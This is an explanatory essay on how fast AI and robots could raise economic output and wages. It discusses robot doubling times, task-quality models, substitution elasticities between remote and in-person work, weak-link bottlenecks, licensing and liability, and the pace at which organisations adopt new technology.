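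During the Second World War, American factories increased their output of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. They did this partly by taking workers and metal from other industries, and the country's total output less than doubled. A tenfold rise in the output of every industry could not rely on such transfers.

The second stage depends on how much labour it takes to build a robot. Suppose that building one, along with its share of the factories, mines and power stations behind it, takes 6,000 hours of robot labour, and that each robot works 6,000 hours a year. If robots spent all their time on this, their number would double in a year. If they spent half their time on it, doubling would take about 1.7 years. If each new robot took 30,000 hours, doubling would take nearly four years even if robots did no other work. The total labour is hard to estimate because it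 includes work at the chip factories and every other supplier.

Doubling also takes longer to produce a large number of robots when it starts from a small one. If the number doubled once a year from 62,500, it would take nearly 11 years to reach 100 million. If people directed by AI had first built ten times as many robots, it would take just over seven years, which is one reason the first stage matters so much to the argument.

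Materials may be the most serious obstacle. Robots cannot build motors without copper, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open, partly because of surveys, permits and construction. Hadshar and Davidson's case is stronger if AI can find substitutes, recycle more or expand existing mines.

Energy seems less of a problem for running the robots than for making them. A hundred million robots that each drew 500 watts around the clock would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a tenth of American electricity consumption. Smelting the metal and building the factories would add to this, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

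Regulation could slow every stage, but some stages more than others. A government that wanted robot factories could approve them on remote sites where few people would be at risk. Household robots would need approval in each country where they were sold, and a record of operating safely around children, pets and stairs.

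## How the remaining human tasks limit the effect

If AI takes over most desk work years before robots can do most physical work, people will still do the rest. Some of that work will be in jobs that AI has partly taken over, such as a lawyer's meetings with clients, and some will be in jobs that AI has barely touched, such as bricklaying. This remaining work could limit how much the whole economy produces, and the people who do it could earn more or less than they do now.

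In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses Amodei's May 2026 remark that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If ten lawyers each spend a tenth of their time on work that AI cannot do, one of them could handle that work for all their cases once AI does the rest. All ten stay busy only if clients bring ten times as many cases, or if it is worth spending ten times as long on the human part of each case.

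### When the rest of the job gets better

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, explain why the extra time might be worth paying for. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer had already named work in which one bad step spoils the whole product after the seal. Gans and Goldfarb represent such work by multiplying the quality levels of a job's tasks instead of adding them.

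Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Output is

(a × h/n)ⁿ.

If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the others, and output becomes

θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a job has four tasks, the working day is eight hours, and two hours' work on a task gives a quality of 1. Output is then 1. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 4/3, and output rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37. Even a machine that did the task worse than the worker would raise output, as long as its quality was above 0.42.

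If machines do three of the four tasks at a quality of 1, the worker can spend all day on the last one, and output is 4. Without the worker, output would fall back to 1, so the employer has good reason to pay well. But once a machine can do the last task at a quality of 4, the worker adds nothing. The employer may let the worker go sooner, once the wage exceeds the value of the quality that would be lost. Pay in such a job could therefore rise for years and then collapse. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate tasks in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the value of automating the next.

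The size of the gain depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A radiologist with twice as long to study a scan is unlikely to be twice as accurate. If quality rises only with the square root of time, automating the first task raises output by 54% instead of 137%. The gain also depends on workers spending the freed time on the remaining tasks. The best customer service agents on Taobao spent longer away from each chat when they had an AI assistant, and their ratings fell.

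Imas uses the model to question the usual exposure rankings. A management consultant has many connected tasks, so AI that prepares slides leaves more time for clients, while a long-haul truck driver mostly drives. A firm that spends $10 million to automate the last human task in a job saves the whole wage, but a firm that automates one task out of twenty still has to pay an employee. Imas therefore thinks truck drivers and warehouse workers may be at greater risk than their exposure scores indicate. But drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with breakdowns, and the number of tasks in a job depends partly on who writes the list.

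*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered among steps it cannot. One likely reason is that people must check and hand over the work more often. If AI can do the first three of six steps, a person can check the result once, but if it can do the first, third and fifth, a person has to step in after each.

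Workers may also need to keep doing a task that a machine could do. A doctor who never takes a patient's history may get worse at diagnosis. *Workflows and Automation* models this kind of learning and finds that automating the first few tasks in a closely related group adds little to output. Automating the rest adds more, because workers no longer need the practice.

### Whether AI removes the expert part

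A job can also become easier or harder to enter. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay and employment depend on whether machines take over the parts of a job that need the most training or those that need the least. Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work moved to computers.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What software mostly took over | Simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | More expert tasks, such as flagging prices below a set level |
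| What was left | Problem-solving and decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| American jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Fewer people can do the accounting clerk's remaining work, so the people who can do it earn more. Almost anyone can do what remains of the inventory clerk's job, so more people enter it and pay falls. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson on taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets set them apart until navigation apps arrived.

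To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson compared American task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks that had appeared or disappeared. They judged how expert each task was by its vocabulary, since specialised work tends to need rare words from a recognisable field. In occupations that lost their simpler tasks, pay generally rose and employment fell, while the opposite happened in those that lost expert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that lost tasks tending to shrink. Autor and Thompson accept that the fall in accounting clerks could also be explained by each clerk becoming so productive that employers needed fewer.

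Machines took over the most skilled part of American translators' work, which should have lowered their pay and brought more people into the job. Their pay has fallen recently, but so have their numbers. The loss of work may have outweighed the effect of easier entry. Entry may also never have become much easier, because correcting a fluent but wrong draft may still need an expert. The fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs looks more like the accounting clerks' case, because AI does many of the simple tasks that employers used to give beginners.

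### If AI did all remote work

Epoch AI studied how much the American economy would grow if AI took over all remote work, which people can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in O*NET and found that 34% were remote. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations, so most occupations would keep at least one important task that AI could not do from a data centre.

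The study then combines the two kinds of work in a production function:

Y = [0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work and N is the amount of all other work. All three start at 1, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between remote and other work. Epoch AI uses two industries to show why σ matters. Farming became far more productive, but people could use only so much food, and farming now makes up 1% to 2% of the American economy. Textiles became more productive in the Industrial Revolution, and their share of Britain's economy grew. As remote work becomes more productive, its share of the economy would shrink like farming's if σ is below 1 and grow like that of textiles if σ is above 1.

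Suppose AI makes remote work 100 times as plentiful, which might take tens of billions of digital workers. If half of the people who did remote work move to other jobs, N rises from 1 to (0.66 + 0.17)/0.66, or 1.26. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and

Y = 1/(0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26) = 1.9.

Other values give very different results:

| σ | Output if no displaced workers move | If half move | If all move |
|---|---|---|---|
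| 0.25 | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 4.8 times | 5.6 times | 6.3 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 26 times | 26 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 31 times | 32 times |

The effect depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1, but changes little between 4 and 10. If σ were 0.5 and half the displaced workers moved, even unlimited remote work would raise output to only about 1.9 times its starting level. Over a decade, that would still mean growth of about 6.6% a year, roughly three times the usual American rate.

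Moving workers into other jobs makes the most difference, proportionally, when σ is low. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, assumes by default that people move freely into tasks that machines cannot yet do, and it also covers the opposite extreme, in which nobody can move. A 55-year-old accountant is unlikely to retrain as an electrician, so assuming that even half of workers move within a decade may be optimistic.

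### The evidence for easy substitution

Epoch AI considers 0.5 a pessimistic lower limit and thinks a tenfold increase in output is probable. Its main evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to working from home. The economy shrank by only about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Epoch AI infers that remote work can readily replace work in person. A rough fit to the data gives a σ of 12.9, but Epoch AI advises great caution with this figure.

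The pandemic is a poor test of this. Accountants working from home still did accountancy and did not replace nurses or lorry drivers, most of whom still went to work. The jobs that moved online were the ones best suited to it, and government payments kept up spending. Epoch AI recognises another possible explanation, that much more work can be done remotely than usually is, with little loss. It replies that AI could then take over a larger share of work, so the gain would still be large. The equation partly supports this. With a remote share of 50% instead of 34%, and half the displaced workers moving, output would rise about threefold at a σ of 0.5, well short of tenfold.

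The study's other comparison is between skilled and unskilled workers. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most values of σ for these two groups lay between 1 and 3, and that the true figure was probably nearer 4 after correction for publication bias. But a graduate can pack boxes if a warehouse is short of staff, whereas a program that does her office work cannot. Skilled and unskilled work also don't correspond to remote and in-person work, since surgeons are highly skilled and work in person, while many call-centre staff need no degree and can work from home.

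Both comparisons also come from modest changes. A hundredfold change could exhaust the easy substitutions, so a high σ measured accurately today could still give a bad forecast. Online banking can replace a visit to a branch, for example, but no online service can repair a roof. Suppose remote work could replace only half of today's non-remote work, leaving the other half, which makes up 33% of the economy. If that 33% combined with everything else at a σ of 0.5, output could rise no more than threefold (1/0.33) unless more people moved into the remaining non-remote work.

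The lower limit of 0.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI bases it on estimates of how readily people swap food for other goods, because few things are harder to replace than food. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's best estimate within software production was 0.25, though for a different pair of inputs.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, think σ is well below 1 for the economy's tasks in general. On this assumption every task is a weak link, because a shortage of any one of them limits the total. At a σ of 0.5, an unlimited supply of tasks that make up a share s of the economy multiplies output by

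1/(1 − s),

if nobody changes jobs. If software is 2% of the economy, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Unlimited supplies of half of all tasks would double output, nine-tenths would raise it tenfold, and 99% a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes at the end, which is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says growth will accelerate greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

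Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, support this with American data since 1950. When a firm switches a task from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines on the tasks already automated.

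In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until about 2060. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040 but expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement between the two groups.

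The simulations are less reliable than the logic behind them. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms had automated each year by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic, and they mark the paper as preliminary. Past machines took over a few tasks each, but a general system might take over many at once, and the formula implies a very rapid rise once few human tasks are left. The weak-links argument is therefore mainly about timing. It is a strong reason to doubt that automating software and office work alone would transform the economy, but a much weaker reason to expect slow growth after robots become capable.

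### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers anything people can do virtually, and a physical sector. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical because someone has to be there in person. More intelligence adds less and less unless the physical sector grows too. In a car factory, for example, better controllers can reduce waste, but they don't raise the machines' top speed.

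Automation has two opposing effects on wages in their model. It raises output, which makes workers more valuable, but it also pushes people out of information work and into physical jobs, where each extra worker adds less because the supply of machines and buildings is limited. In the main simulation, wages first rise and then fall. Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* reports Marinescu's warning that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks. In another simulation, where the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising until AI has taken over all information work and later level off. Several of the numbers behind these results are illustrative, so the model is a better guide to what could happen than to when. The share of people in information work is worth watching, because automation can lower wages in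 the model only if that share falls.

Kording and Marinescu draw the opposite conclusion from the pandemic to Epoch AI's. Pupils learned less when schools closed, and districts that taught online did worse. National accounts largely measure a state school's output by what it costs to run, so the loss would barely show up in them. The modest fall in GDP may therefore make remote work look like a better replacement for the classroom than it was.

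Their evidence on intelligence itself is weaker. They point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, but differences between people are weak evidence about the effect of adding billions of capable systems. In the model, physical equipment also grows independently of AI. If AI designs better robots or finds quicker ways to build, the physical limit rises as well.

### Work that growth can do without

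Restrepo sets these limits aside by assuming that computers can eventually do every kind of work. In this model, work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work grows too or becomes immensely valuable. Producing energy, growing food and doing science are likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it and without its price rising out of control. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples.

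In the long run machines do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because the amount of computing keeps growing and the number of people does not. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which led Simon to expect people to keep the work at which they were relatively better. But if only people could grow food, for example, it would become scarcer relative to everything else until it was worth using computers and machines to grow more. A shortage of live theatre would not have this effect, so people might keep performing even though machines could do it. Some of the last human jobs may then be ones that machines could do but that growth does not depend on.

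The order of automation before that point depends on whether computing or new methods are scarce. If computing is scarce, machines first take over the tasks within each skill that need the least computing, and wages change gradually. If computing is plentiful and new methods are scarce, machines take over each task as soon as someone discovers how to automate it. Workers whose tasks remain can earn a large premium for a time, then lose it suddenly when machines take over the last of those tasks.

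Restrepo expects wages as a whole to stay above their earlier level because a small group could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as people did before, so they would not accept less outside it than they could earn there. This reasoning fails if the zone also needs land or energy that the AGI economy has made expensive, though Restrepo thinks AI would help increase the supply of both.

### Licences, liability and the wish for a person

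Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for any lack of a human touch. Few parents, to use his example, would keep a sick child from a vastly better diagnostic system because it was not a person. But sometimes the person is part of what the customer is buying. People still follow chess matches between human champions, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. The same may be true of funerals, live music and some therapy. Yet many customers were happy to give up bank tellers and travel agents when machines were quicker, so a preference for people in one service doesn't prove much about another.

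The law can reserve work for people even if customers would accept a machine. About a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational licence. Governments can change such rules, though usually after seeing evidence. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of drug. If all 250 were correct, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate for that class was below about 1.2%, which might be acceptable for skin creams but not for blood thinners.

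Licensing rules also protect a professional's authority to approve work more than they protect jobs. Even if a qualified engineer must approve every bridge design, AI can still do the calculations that junior engineers once did, and one engineer might approve many more designs.

Liability requires someone who can pay for a mistake, but not necessarily someone who does the work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. After such a ruling, a firm can put staff back in charge, limit what the chatbot may discuss, or accept occasional payouts. It is likely to choose staff where one error could cost more than years of wages.

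### How fast organisations adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest case for slow change. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting them, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Their historical example is factory electrification, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to raise productivity clearly. At first many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

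"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes can kill. Hospitals have good reason to be slow. The medical software company Epic sold them a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use.

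Gwern agrees that firms are built around people and must redesign their processes to benefit from AI, but differs on the pace of adoption. Old arrangements can hold a technology back for years before a crisis abruptly speeds up its use, and new firms can start without those arrangements. Slow average adoption in the early years would then be a poor guide to the later pace.

A general AI system can do some of the work of redesigning a workplace around itself, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It can read old code, write the software that connects two databases, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. This is a serious objection to arguments based on the history of electricity, and it gets stronger as agents become more reliable. But AI cannot give a regulator's approval or a works council's consent, and it cannot collect a year of safety records in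 a month.

Suppose a hospital needs a year to connect its systems, a year to rewrite procedures and retrain staff, and a year of supervised trials. If AI cut the first two stages by 80%, the change would take 1.4 years instead of three. Even if those stages took no time, the trials would still take a year. A marketing agency with the same first two stages but no trials could finish in under five months.
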